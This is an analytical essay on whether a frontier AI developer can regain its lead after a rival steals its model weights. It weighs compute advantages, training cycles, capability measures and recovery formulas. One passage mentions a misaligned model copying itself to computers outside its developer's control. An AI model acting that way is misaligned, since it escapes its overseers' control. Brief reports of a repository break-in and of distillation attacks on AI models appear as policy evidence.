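# Can an AI Leader Rebuild Its Lead After Its Model Is Stolen?

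## The dispute and what a theft of weights takes

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model and train it further. The companies that build the most capable models therefore keep their weights secret, and a rival that stole them would immediately have a model as good as the best in the world. Analysts disagree about how long the rival would keep that position. The answer matters for security policy because a loss that the company could recover from within months would justify much less protection than a lasting one.

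Suppose that one AI developer, the leader, is six months ahead of its nearest rival, so its best model can already do what the rival's models would manage six months from now. The rival, which has fewer chips, steals a copy of that model and eliminates the lead. The leader still has the original weights, its data centres and its staff, and it may already be training a successor. The rival now has a model it could not have built, but no more chips than before. Some analysts expect the leader to pull ahead again because it can produce new models faster. Others expect the rival to stay level, or so close behind that the leader's remaining margin is of little use.

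### What goes into a model and what a copy carries

Weights are numbers that developers set by training the model. A program feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly, and it repeats this until the model performs well. In a 2024 report on protecting weights, the US research organisation RAND describes them as the "learnable parameters" that encode a model's core capabilities. The largest models have trillions of them. Training is very expensive, but the result is a file, and a copy works as well as the original.

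The expense comes from four inputs. Compute is the processing power developers need to run experiments, train the model and run the finished model. Data is the text, code and other material the model learns from. Researchers design the model and decide what to try next. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to build and train models efficiently, much of it learned from failed experiments. *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists the same four inputs and ranks compute first, on the ground that the other three are useless without enough of it.

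A copy of the weights carries the four inputs to very different degrees:

| Input | What comes with the weights | What stays with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The result of the training run, at no training cost to the thief | The chips, and so the capacity to run many copies, test ideas and train a successor |
| Data | Whatever the model learned from the data | The data sets, and the means of making new ones |
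| Researchers | Nothing directly | The people and their experience |
| Algorithmic secrets | The architecture, meaning how the parts of the model fit together | Most of the training methods |

It is uncertain how much a thief can learn about algorithms from the weights alone. Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which its author describes as hastily written, argues that weights reveal the architecture and little else. But if the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, or if the model keeps learning while it works inside the company, Banerjee grants that the weights may also contain some trade secrets, which a thief could extract by questioning the model. A commenter on the post, who like Banerjee offers no measurements, doubted that current models contain much information about how their developers trained them, but thought that a thief might infer some of the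 training data.

In the summer of 2026, by contrast, an incident at OpenAI exposed algorithmic secrets but not weights. Three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron got into the company's private code repository and reported the flaw to OpenAI. The repository contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets", according to *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Zhang's Chinese account, *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, adds that the repository does not contain the weights of OpenAI's models. OpenAI said the researchers read only a limited amount of repository metadata and code changes.

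OpenAI evidently stores the two assets separately, so a thief might get either one without the other. But a capable thief may well get both. Banerjee thinks an attacker able to steal a developer's weights has probably taken many of its algorithmic secrets too. Theft of the weights alone is the simplest case to analyse, but perhaps not the most likely.

### What a thief gains and lacks

Banerjee lists seven considerations for someone thinking of stealing a frontier model, one at the limit of current capabilities. Two of them amount to reasons the thief would be disappointed. One is the shortage of algorithmic insight, and the other is that the thief would struggle to make money by selling access to the model. A state such as Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices, and OpenAI also benefits from economies of scale. Even if the stolen model were unreleased, OpenAI could release its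 own best model and undercut the thief.

Selling the weights themselves to another government looks only slightly better. Banerjee imagines a price of $100 million or more, but doubts that figure. A buyer gains little by paying for a stolen model if open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a couple of months behind the frontier.

The thief is more certain to benefit from misuse. With some further training, the thief could remove the model's safeguards and then use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. This takes only one sufficiently capable copy, so the thief doesn't need to keep pace with the leader, and nothing the leader builds afterwards undoes the harm. Banerjee also considers thieves who are not ordinary competitors: activists who would publish the weights on principle, and a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) that copies itself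 to computers outside the developer's control.

The remaining item bears most directly on the race between leader and thief. Developers use some models internally before releasing them, and such a model may speed up AI research. Banerjee's example is a hypothetical GPT-8 that makes OpenAI's research five times faster. In the example, a country that stole it could speed up its own research just as much, which would make it far easier to leapfrog the leader. This assumes that the thief gets the whole speed-up despite having fewer chips for running copies of the model and testing the ideas they produce. Banerjee does not argue for that assumption, and the thief would gain less if it were false. Banerjee thinks a model that doesn't speed up research may be much less worth stealing.

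### Stock and flow

Economists distinguish a stock, an amount that exists at one moment, from a flow, an amount per unit of time. Money in a bank account is a stock, and a salary is a flow. A finished model is like the money in the account, while the chips, staff, data and working knowledge that go into making the next model are more like the job that pays the salary. Someone who steals the weights ends up with the same model as the leader, who keeps the original, but the leader's ability to make new models is much harder to copy.

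The thief gets the model as it was on the date of the theft. If the leader deploys a successor eight months later, the thief will be behind unless it has improved its copy or built something better by then. The theft determines the initial gap between the two, and after that the gap depends on how fast each improves its models.

A comparison by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, shows why the distinction matters. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, he asks readers to imagine that the Nazis had obtained an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. That would have been a catastrophe, but Germany would have gained only a stock of bombs, without the reactors and enrichment plants needed to make more. The comparison understates the problem in one respect, because a bomb works only once, while a thief can run a stolen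 model indefinitely on as many chips as it has.

Stock and flow overlap somewhat for AI. A thief can train stolen weights further, which saves work on the next model, and a model that can do AI research is part of the capacity to make new models. Aschenbrenner's assessment of theft changes once models can do that research. In 2024, he conceded that stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would not help China much without the recipe behind it, but he was alarmed by the prospect of losing the weights of later systems.

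### The case for rebuilding

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in which China steals both algorithmic secrets and finished weights from US developers and still stays three to six months behind through 2028. The group writes that "it all comes down to compute". The United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips, and the forecasters expect the leading American project to keep more computing power than a Chinese national effort, even one that pools almost all the country's chips. They do not think talent can make up the difference, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. They also think algorithmic secrets leak so readily between companies, through routes such as hiring and published papers, that no one holds a large advantage in them for long.

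The scenario is a forecast whose outcome follows from the forecasters' assumptions about chips, so it is not evidence that stolen weights fail to close a gap. The forecasters agree that China will be in a strong position if the decisive period of AI progress comes in the 2030s instead of 2027 and 2028, because by then it may be making its own advanced chips.

Anthropic describes how an advantage in chips could grow. A developer with more compute can run more experiments and so find more ways to improve how it trains models. Those improvements make each chip more productive. Anthropic says that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and then into a durable lead. The company estimates that US models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if the US government closes the routes by which Chinese developers obtain American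 chips and copy American models.

Anthropic's argument does not deal with stolen weights, but one can infer from it that if a lead comes from compute, losing one model leaves the source of the lead intact. In the same paper, however, Anthropic says Chinese developers are close behind partly because of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If that is right, copying can keep the gap small for as long as it continues, whatever the difference in chips. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors, although that does not affect whether the mechanism works.

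### The case for lasting loss

Aschenbrenner mainly fears that China will steal a model that can do the work of an AI researcher, just as such models begin to speed up their own development. China could then automate AI research immediately, even from far behind, and "any lead the US had would vanish". On this view, the leader's other advantages matter less because the stolen model would give the thief much of the capacity to make new ones.

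He also responds to people who expect the United States to stay just ahead after a theft by being faster in other ways. He argues that China may be able to build larger data centres than the United States and may proceed with less caution, so having equally good models could be enough for China to win. He and the AI Futures Project disagree about who will have more compute, and evidence on chips and power stations can help settle that question.

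His other reply is that even if the United States does come out ahead, a lead of one or two months is worth far less than a lead of one or two years. The longer lead would give a developer time to slow down and make a dangerous system safe, while the shorter one would mean racing through the most hazardous period with no room for error. This argument is compatible with the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which the American lead survives but is only three to six months long. Part of the dispute is therefore about how long a lead has to be to be worth having.

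Harjas (2026) raises the same worry in a more recent post, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, arguing that the theft of a superhuman automated researcher "would erase America's advantage at the worst possible moment" and leave US developers with no lead to use for safety work. Harjas takes the Hacktron break-in as a sign of how easily a state could do the same, and concludes that the United States should not let its developers advance the frontier until they can withstand attacks by states. The break-in is good evidence of weak security, but it doesn't show how long the damage from a theft would last.

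### The state of the evidence

No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier developer's weights, but claims of espionage are common. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that all the leading US labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Aschenbrenner points to the arrest of a Chinese national accused of taking important AI code from Google. None of these is a known case of a rival running a stolen frontier model.

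The lack of any publicly reported theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Banerjee notes that a state that stole an American model would damage its diplomatic relations if the theft became known, and that the original developer could probably recognise its model if the thief published it or sold access to it. A state that wanted the model for its own research would therefore have good reason to keep it secret.

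All the evidence on what follows a theft is therefore indirect. The closest real-world parallel is distillation. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six China-based companies had used it on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation only approximates the original model, so it should close less of the gap than theft would. But a copier can repeat it with every new model the leader releases, whereas a thief must break in again to get the next set of weights.

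## What it means to rebuild a lead, and how fast it can be done

A developer can be ahead of a rival in time, in measured capability, or in the number of copies of its best model that it can run. Theft of that model eliminates the leads in time and capability but not the lead in copies, so whether the leader has rebuilt its lead a year later depends on which kind of lead is meant.

### Months, scores and copies

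A lead in time is the number of months since the leader first had the capability that its rival has now. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese developers have reached the same level about seven months later on average. The gaps range from four to 14 months.

The size of a lead depends on which ability is compared. According to Cain, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, evaluators ranked it third on a leading capability index, behind two American systems, but first on a prominent coding leaderboard. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones at breaking into and defending computers. Release dates can also understate a lead. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises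 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the leading companies have unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones.

A lead in capability is a difference in scores, usually on an index that combines many tests. Dividing that difference by the rate at which scores are rising converts it into time. The forum user dprkay (2026) did this in *dprkay's Shortform* for two of Anthropic's internal models, which differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points from public models with the same dates. At the trend of 29 points a year, that gap equals about three weeks of progress. If scores were rising half as fast, it would equal about six weeks.

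A deeper problem with scores is that a point may not always represent the same amount of ability. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units in this sense. Measuring a lead in months avoids part of this problem. It requires ranking models to find which of the leader's past models the rival now matches, but it doesn't require a score with equal units.

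If two developers have the same model but one has ten times as many suitable chips, that developer can run more copies and get much more work from them, such as writing code or running experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that frontier companies can run more of the best models to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. Raw processing power can be a misleading measure of how much AI work a developer can run. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

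An invented example shows how different measures of a lead can give different results. Suppose the leader gains two points a month on some index and is six months, or 12 points, ahead of a rival with a tenth of its chips. The rival then draws level by stealing the leader's newest model. From then on the leader gains four points a month and the rival three, so after a year the leader has added 48 points and the rival 36. The leader is 12 points ahead again, but at its new pace that is a lead of three months.

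| Measure of the lead | Before the theft | Just after it | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 months | 0 | 3 months |
| Score | 12 points | 0 | 12 points |
| Copies the leader can run for each of the thief's | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The leader has recovered its whole lead in score but only half its lead in time, and it never lost its advantage in the number of copies it can run. If the thief had doubled its chips relative to the leader's during the year, that advantage would have halved while the leads in score and time grew.

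Time is the right measure for Aschenbrenner's concern about having room to slow down. A developer's lead in months is how long it can pause before a rival that keeps working catches up, however large the gap in points. In a race to find and fix software flaws, the number of copies might matter more. Below, a lead means a lead in time unless another measure is named.

### How long a new model takes

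A leader rebuilds its lead by making better models, so the length of a training cycle matters. The cycle runs from the start of work on a new model to the day that model is in use, including experiments, pretraining, post-training and testing.

Release dates make the time needed to rebuild a lead look very short. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable in five months, from Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 to Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, notes that Fable 5.1 had come out two months before Fable 5.2. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

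OpenAI's numbering shows the difference between a release and a generation more clearly. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra* points out that GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, about two months after the last update to GPT-5.6 but about a year after the original GPT-5. A developer can release versions two months apart by training an existing base model further, without repeating the pretraining, and by preparing several models at once.

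Version numbers don't reliably show which of these a developer has done. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the release as an upgrade of the company's existing models. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, lists the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, as June 2026. That would put the release about five months after the data ends. The cutoff doesn't show whether Anthropic pretrained a new base model, because a developer can also add recent data to an old one.

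Pretraining alone takes several months. Epoch AI uses three months as a round figure for a new run, and the forum commenter gw writes in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that outsiders' usual estimate for the largest runs is three to four months. Adding chips does not always shorten a run, because developers often use them to train a larger model instead. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) for GPT-6 Astra, its largest run up to then.

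A developer that starts a training run early gets more months of training but commits itself to older algorithms and chips, so there is an economic limit to how long a run should be. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold, which together make training about four times as efficient each year. In a simplified version of the calculation, a run of T years that must end on a fixed date achieves an amount of training proportional to T × 4.05^(−T). This is greatest when T = 1/ln 4.05, or about 8.6 months, which matches Epoch's central estimate. The uncertainty is wide, from about six to 14 months. Faster progress favours shorter runs; if algorithms improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, the same formula would give a best length of just under five months.

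Post-training and testing come after pretraining. OpenAI had finished pretraining a model code-named Spud by March 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to expect a very strong model in "a few weeks", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. gw infers from public information that there was a gap of five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2.

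The experiments that come before a training run are harder to date. Epoch AI finds that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments rather than final training runs. gw writes that Greg Brockman of OpenAI described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A generation can take much longer than the gap between one base model and the next if it is counted from the first successful experiment.

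A cycle of roughly six to 12 months fits these reports, with releases every two or three months along the way. The estimate is loose because developers rarely publish the dates their runs start. After a theft, the leader's next release might be only weeks away, because work on it began long before. But if the leader responds by starting a larger run, it will probably take at least six months to put the result into use. A thief that trains a new model from scratch faces the same delay, although it can improve the stolen one sooner.

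### The speed limit on recovery

Suppose the stolen model was d months old, meaning that the leader first had its capabilities d months before the theft. On the day of the theft, the leader is then still d months ahead. Afterwards the thief moves at a fraction f of the leader's pace. In s months the leader makes s months of progress and the thief makes fs, so the lead becomes

d + s − fs = d + (1 − f)s.

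To find when an old lead of G months returns, set this equal to G and solve for s:

s = (G − d) / (1 − f).

In the example with the index, d was 0 and f was three quarters, so the leader was three months ahead after a year. The table below assumes an old lead of seven months and a stolen model that was one month old.

| Thief's pace (f) | Lead after 6 months | Lead after 12 months | Time until the lead is 7 months again |
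|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the thief stands still) | 7 months | 13 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 2.2 months | 3.4 months | 30 months |
| 1 (the thief keeps level) | 1 month | 1 month | never |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Seven months is Epoch's average for Chinese developers, but the age of the stolen model and the values of f are made up. The true value of f depends on the thief's chips, staff and data, on how far it can improve the stolen model, and on how much AI research that model can do.

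The waiting time is most sensitive to f when the thief is nearly as fast as the leader. Raising f from 0 to 0.1 adds less than a month to the wait, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 30 months. Two analysts who both think the thief will be "somewhat slower" could therefore disagree by years about when the leader recovers. If f is above 1, the thief overtakes the leader. At f = 1.1, it would close the leader's remaining one-month lead in ten months.

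The formula also implies that, as long as the thief's model doesn't get worse, a lead in time cannot grow by more than one month per month, however many chips the leader has. Even if the leader doubled its rate of progress, it would still need at least six months to go from one month ahead to seven. The faster progress would put it further ahead in capability by then, but the thief would still have a model that the leader first had seven months earlier.

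Rivals' pace before any theft is only a rough guide to f. Epoch AI describes the lag of open models behind the frontier as roughly constant, which means they advance at about the leader's pace and f is about 1. But some of that pace may come from imitating the leader, and a thief that has caught up has less to imitate.

Real progress is also less smooth than the formula, which gives only the average course of the lead. The gap at any moment could be well above or below that average. A thief that spends four months training a new model may show no improvement until the end and then close much of the gap at once. The leader's progress can be uneven too. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then made rapid gains from March 2026, when several improvements arrived together. If a thief had taken OpenAI's best model just before those gains, OpenAI would have pulled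 away much faster than at its average pace.

People who are confident of a quick recovery sometimes speak of the leader being ahead again within one training cycle. For a full recovery within C months, the thief's pace can be at most

f = 1 − (G − d) / C.

Suppose the leader was seven months ahead and the stolen model is one month old. With a six-month cycle, the leader can rebuild its lead within one cycle only if the thief makes no progress. With a 12-month cycle, it can do so if the thief moves at no more than half the leader's pace. A lead of 14 months, the top of Epoch's range, can't be rebuilt even in a 12-month cycle, because the leader would need 13 months if the thief made no progress.

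A small original lead is much easier to rebuild. If the leader was only four months ahead before the theft, it can recover in six months against a thief that progresses half as fast. With the seven-month lead, it can recover just as quickly if the stolen model was already four months old, because it then has only three months to regain. A leader that already has a much better model than the stolen one may therefore have lost little.

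Leading developers sometimes have such models in reserve. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra that also includes an internal model. How much a reserve model helps depends on which systems the thief can reach. A thief who can copy only the model that serves customers leaves the reserve intact, but one who reaches the company's research systems might take the newest model and reduce d to almost nothing.

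### What a month of lead is worth

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress with a "time horizon". It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve relating task length to a model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to the time a skilled person would need, which is not necessarily how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

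The longest time horizon of any AI model doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). Recent growth has been faster. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in early 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

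At the old pace of progress, a developer seven months ahead had a model that could handle tasks twice as long as its rival's model could. At the new pace, a seven-month lead means handling tasks almost four times as long, and a 3.6-month lead is enough to handle tasks twice as long. A leader that cares more about capability than months can therefore recover sooner. If the stolen model is one month old and the thief moves at half the leader's pace, the leader needs 12 months to regain its seven-month lead, but only about five months to again handle tasks twice as long as the thief's model can.

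A second measurement also points to faster progress. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can only partly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

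The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. Human completion times for the tasks are uncertain, and in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in them could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test. Estimates for single models can be very imprecise. Cotra gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, up from about five hours for Opus 4.5.

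Doublings also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models are now well beyond 30-minute tasks, so a doubling today may represent more progress than some earlier ones did.

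The gains may not carry over to the work that would decide a race between developers. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that models do worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. If Naam's comparison is right, a few months' lead gives a developer less of an advantage in its own research than the 3.6-month doubling time suggests.

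## The argument that more computing power restores the lead

People who expect the leader to recover usually start from its chips, which let it train new models faster than the thief can. The argument has four premises:

1. The quality of the next model depends on how much compute goes into it.
2. Finding better algorithms also takes compute, so a thief can't easily replace missing chips with ideas.
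3. Chips are physical goods, which no one can copy the way a thief copies a file.
4. The leader's advantage in chips is large and will last.

If all four are true, the thief progresses more slowly than the leader and the lead returns. How long a lead returns depends on how many more chips the leader has, and even the AI Futures Project, which thinks compute decides the race, expects only a modest advantage. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and it expected those shares to hold through 2027. But many competing firms share the American chips, so the forecasters gave the leading American project only 15–20% of world compute. They gave a Chinese national project 10%, assuming China would pool two-thirds of its chips. The American advantage is therefore five to one between the countries but at most two to one between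 the projects, which is why the forecast lead is only three to six months.

### How chips translate into months

Researchers have found that a model's errors fall predictably as its training compute grows, a pattern known as a scaling law. Anthropic writes that most past gains in AI performance came from using more compute. Better algorithms have a similar effect because they get the same result from fewer operations. Analysts therefore multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute.

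This gives a rough way to convert an advantage in chips into a lead in time. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's compute, both have the same algorithms, and the effective compute of each grows by a factor of g every year. The follower's best model today then matches the one the leader could train L years ago, where g^L = R. Solving for L gives

L = ln R / ln g.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses trends in which the compute of the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives a growth rate, g, of 14.

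| Leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's | Resulting lead |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.8 months |
| 2 | 3.2 months |
| 5 | 7.3 months |
| 10 | 10.5 months |

The compute shares given by the AI Futures Project imply a ratio between 1.5 and 2, which means a lead of about two to three months, slightly less than the group forecasts. The formula overestimates the lead when the gap is tenfold. Leading Chinese developers have had roughly a tenth of the American leaders' compute, so the formula predicts a lag of ten and a half months, but Epoch AI measured an average of about seven. Copying may explain the difference. Epoch AI also points out that the models with the most training compute aren't always the best, and thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, were probably inefficient for their size.

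A theft reduces the lag to zero but leaves R unchanged. Suppose a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips uses the stolen model as it is and trains its own models from scratch. For ten and a half months, none of its own models will be better than the stolen one. During that time the lead grows by one month per month, which is as fast as a lead in time can grow. It then stays at ten and a half months, the length that the chips support. Any part of the old lead that came from something else, such as better training methods, would not return this way. If the thief can improve the stolen model, recovery takes longer.

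### Diminishing returns

Gundlach and colleagues use scaling laws to argue that developers with small budgets will approach the performance of the richest ones, because each increase in compute improves performance less than the one before. This seems to contradict the argument that more computing power restores the lead.

Their measure of performance is loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. They take the relationship between loss and training compute C, in operations, to be

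loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. Ten times more compute cuts the part of the loss above 1.7 by about 30%, so each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. If the leader uses 10^25 operations and the follower uses 10^24, their losses differ by about 0.06. If both use a hundred times more compute, the leader still has ten times as much as the follower, but the difference in loss halves to 0.03.

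Gundlach and colleagues apply the formula to a more extreme case, in which one developer spends $1,000 on each training run forever while the leader's spending grows 3.57-fold a year. Under their equations, the difference in loss widens for a little over three years and then narrows, even though the poorer developer never raises its budget. With an older estimate of the scaling law, the difference starts to narrow after about ten years.

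Measured in months, however, the leader's advantage grows. Better algorithms and cheaper chips raise the poorer developer's effective compute 3.9-fold a year, while the leader's grows 14-fold. The poorer developer therefore progresses at just over half the leader's pace (ln 3.9 / ln 14) and falls almost six months further behind every year. The difference in loss still shrinks because each later month of the leader's progress reduces the loss by less.

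Diminishing returns are no reason to expect the lead in time to disappear, but they could make it less valuable, depending on how much a small difference in loss matters. Gundlach and colleagues convert loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and again find that the gap opens and then closes. However, no model in their data scored above 80%, so their fitted curve has a ceiling that makes the scores converge. When a task requires several correct answers in a row, the richer developer keeps its advantage for longer.

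They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. Their formula gives about 43 tokens (words or parts of words) when the models' losses differ by 0.06, and 88 tokens when they differ by 0.03. The amount doubles, as their argument requires, but 88 tokens is only a short paragraph, so two models with a 0.03 difference in loss are not yet close to indistinguishable.

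The data on actual models are mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, the best scores on a harder version of MMLU quickly approached the best scores of any model. When Gundlach and colleagues instead grouped models by size, as a stand-in for training compute, the results were inconclusive, and the gap may have been constant or growing. They are also unsure that their model applies to reinforcement learning or to training on data that AI systems produce, because these methods can teach skills that aren't in human text. This reservation matters because developers now rely on reinforcement learning to make models reason.

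Small differences can matter a great deal in direct competition. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz give the example of chess, where a slightly better player can win most of the games, and think the same may be true of AI in trading and law. It might also be true when one side's AI systems attack computers and the other's defend them.

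*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends the analysis to the compute used to run a model. It compares two equally capable models with different amounts of compute for a single task, like those of the leader and the thief just after a theft. Extra compute improves the result predictably over a wide range, and then the gains fade. They have faded sharply even on METR's time horizon, which has no upper limit. The leader's additional chips therefore do little to improve its copy's performance on any one task, although they let it work on many more tasks at once.

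### Why better algorithms also take compute

Anthropic argues that a thief with few chips cannot rely on better methods to make up for the shortage, because finding those methods takes experiments, which also require chips.

Developers' budgets support this argument. Epoch AI finds that even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with little compute, spend much more of it on experiments than on final training runs. They would not need to run so many experiments if they could simply copy what works from richer companies. The AI Futures Project notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. In the group's own model of AI research, a thousandfold increase in the number of top researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold, because the researchers must share the same chips for their tests. The 25-fold figure comes from the forecasters' assumptions, not from measurement.

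The history of AI research also gives this argument some support. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Google developed the scaling laws, the first reasoning models, and the modern language models built on the transformer design. Both companies have a great deal of compute, but they also employ many of the best researchers, so it's unclear from their record whether compute or talent mattered more.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the usual counterexample. Epoch AI estimates that it trained its reasoning model R1 with 4 × 10^24 operations and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1, a similar model. A shortage of chips can push developers to look for savings that richer companies neglect. A company with far more expensive training runs loses more when a risky idea fails, so it may keep to methods it knows. But o1 came first, so DeepSeek knew from the start that such a model was possible.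 The AI Futures Project adds that DeepSeek had bought many chips just before export controls took effect.

Anthropic claims that an advantage in compute compounds into an algorithmic one, which is a stronger claim than that research takes compute. If the leader's discoveries accumulated and stayed secret, its lead would grow even if the ratio of chips stayed the same. Epoch AI tentatively thinks that neither the overall compute gap between the countries nor the capability gap has changed much. If so, either the compounding is weak or something offsets it. The AI Futures Project thinks that secrets leak, while Anthropic blames smuggled chips and distillation. A steady lag is consistent with both explanations.

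Anthropic's explanation also supports its requests to the US government for tighter controls on chips, penalties for distillation and help for American AI exports. If the government granted the first two, the lag should start to grow, and the compounding might become visible.

### Who gains when AI becomes cheaper to build

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but $5 in 2021. Such savings do not necessarily favour the developer with less money. Heim and Pilz explain why by separating two effects.

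The access effect is that each level of performance becomes cheaper over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that any budget, including the largest, buys better performance over time. Followers soon reach the leader's earlier levels, but the leader uses the same savings to reach a new level first. Heim and Pilz assume that everyone benefits equally from the savings and that budgets stay constant. If the leader's budget grows faster than its followers' budgets, as it has in practice, its advantage increases.

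They name two developments that would weaken the leader's position. If performance has a ceiling, followers catch up because the leader can't improve any further. This happened in reading handwritten digits, where programs have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. And if the leader publishes its weights, others no longer need the compute to train the model. A theft also removes that need, but only for the thief. The thief immediately gets a level of performance that the access effect would later have brought within its budget, which saves it a wait about as long as the old lead. The performance effect still favours the leader.

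Epoch AI argues that an efficiency gain narrows the gap in effective compute between two developers only if it helps the one with less compute more. When one developer has ten times as much compute as the other, a new method that makes both five times as efficient leaves the gap at tenfold. If the method helps only the developer with less compute, the gap falls to twofold.

Epoch AI applies the test to three ways of catching up. New inventions fail it, and may even favour the side with more compute, because some of them save more compute at larger scales. Epoch's example is the transformer. Suppose a method makes a small training run twice as efficient and a large one ten times as efficient. A developer with ten times its rival's compute would then have 50 times its rival's effective compute, so the method could widen the gap even if it were public. This makes it less likely that a thief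 could keep up by using published research, at least for inventions of this type.

Copying other people's inventions helps a little more. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information. Their version scored about 80%, compared with 90% for the original. But rich developers also read poorer developers' papers and hire their staff, so ideas flow in both directions. Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

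Distillation passes the test more clearly, and Epoch AI guesses that it narrows the gap severalfold without closing it. Overall, Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though it calls its evidence limited and does not rule out a breakthrough that would change this conclusion.

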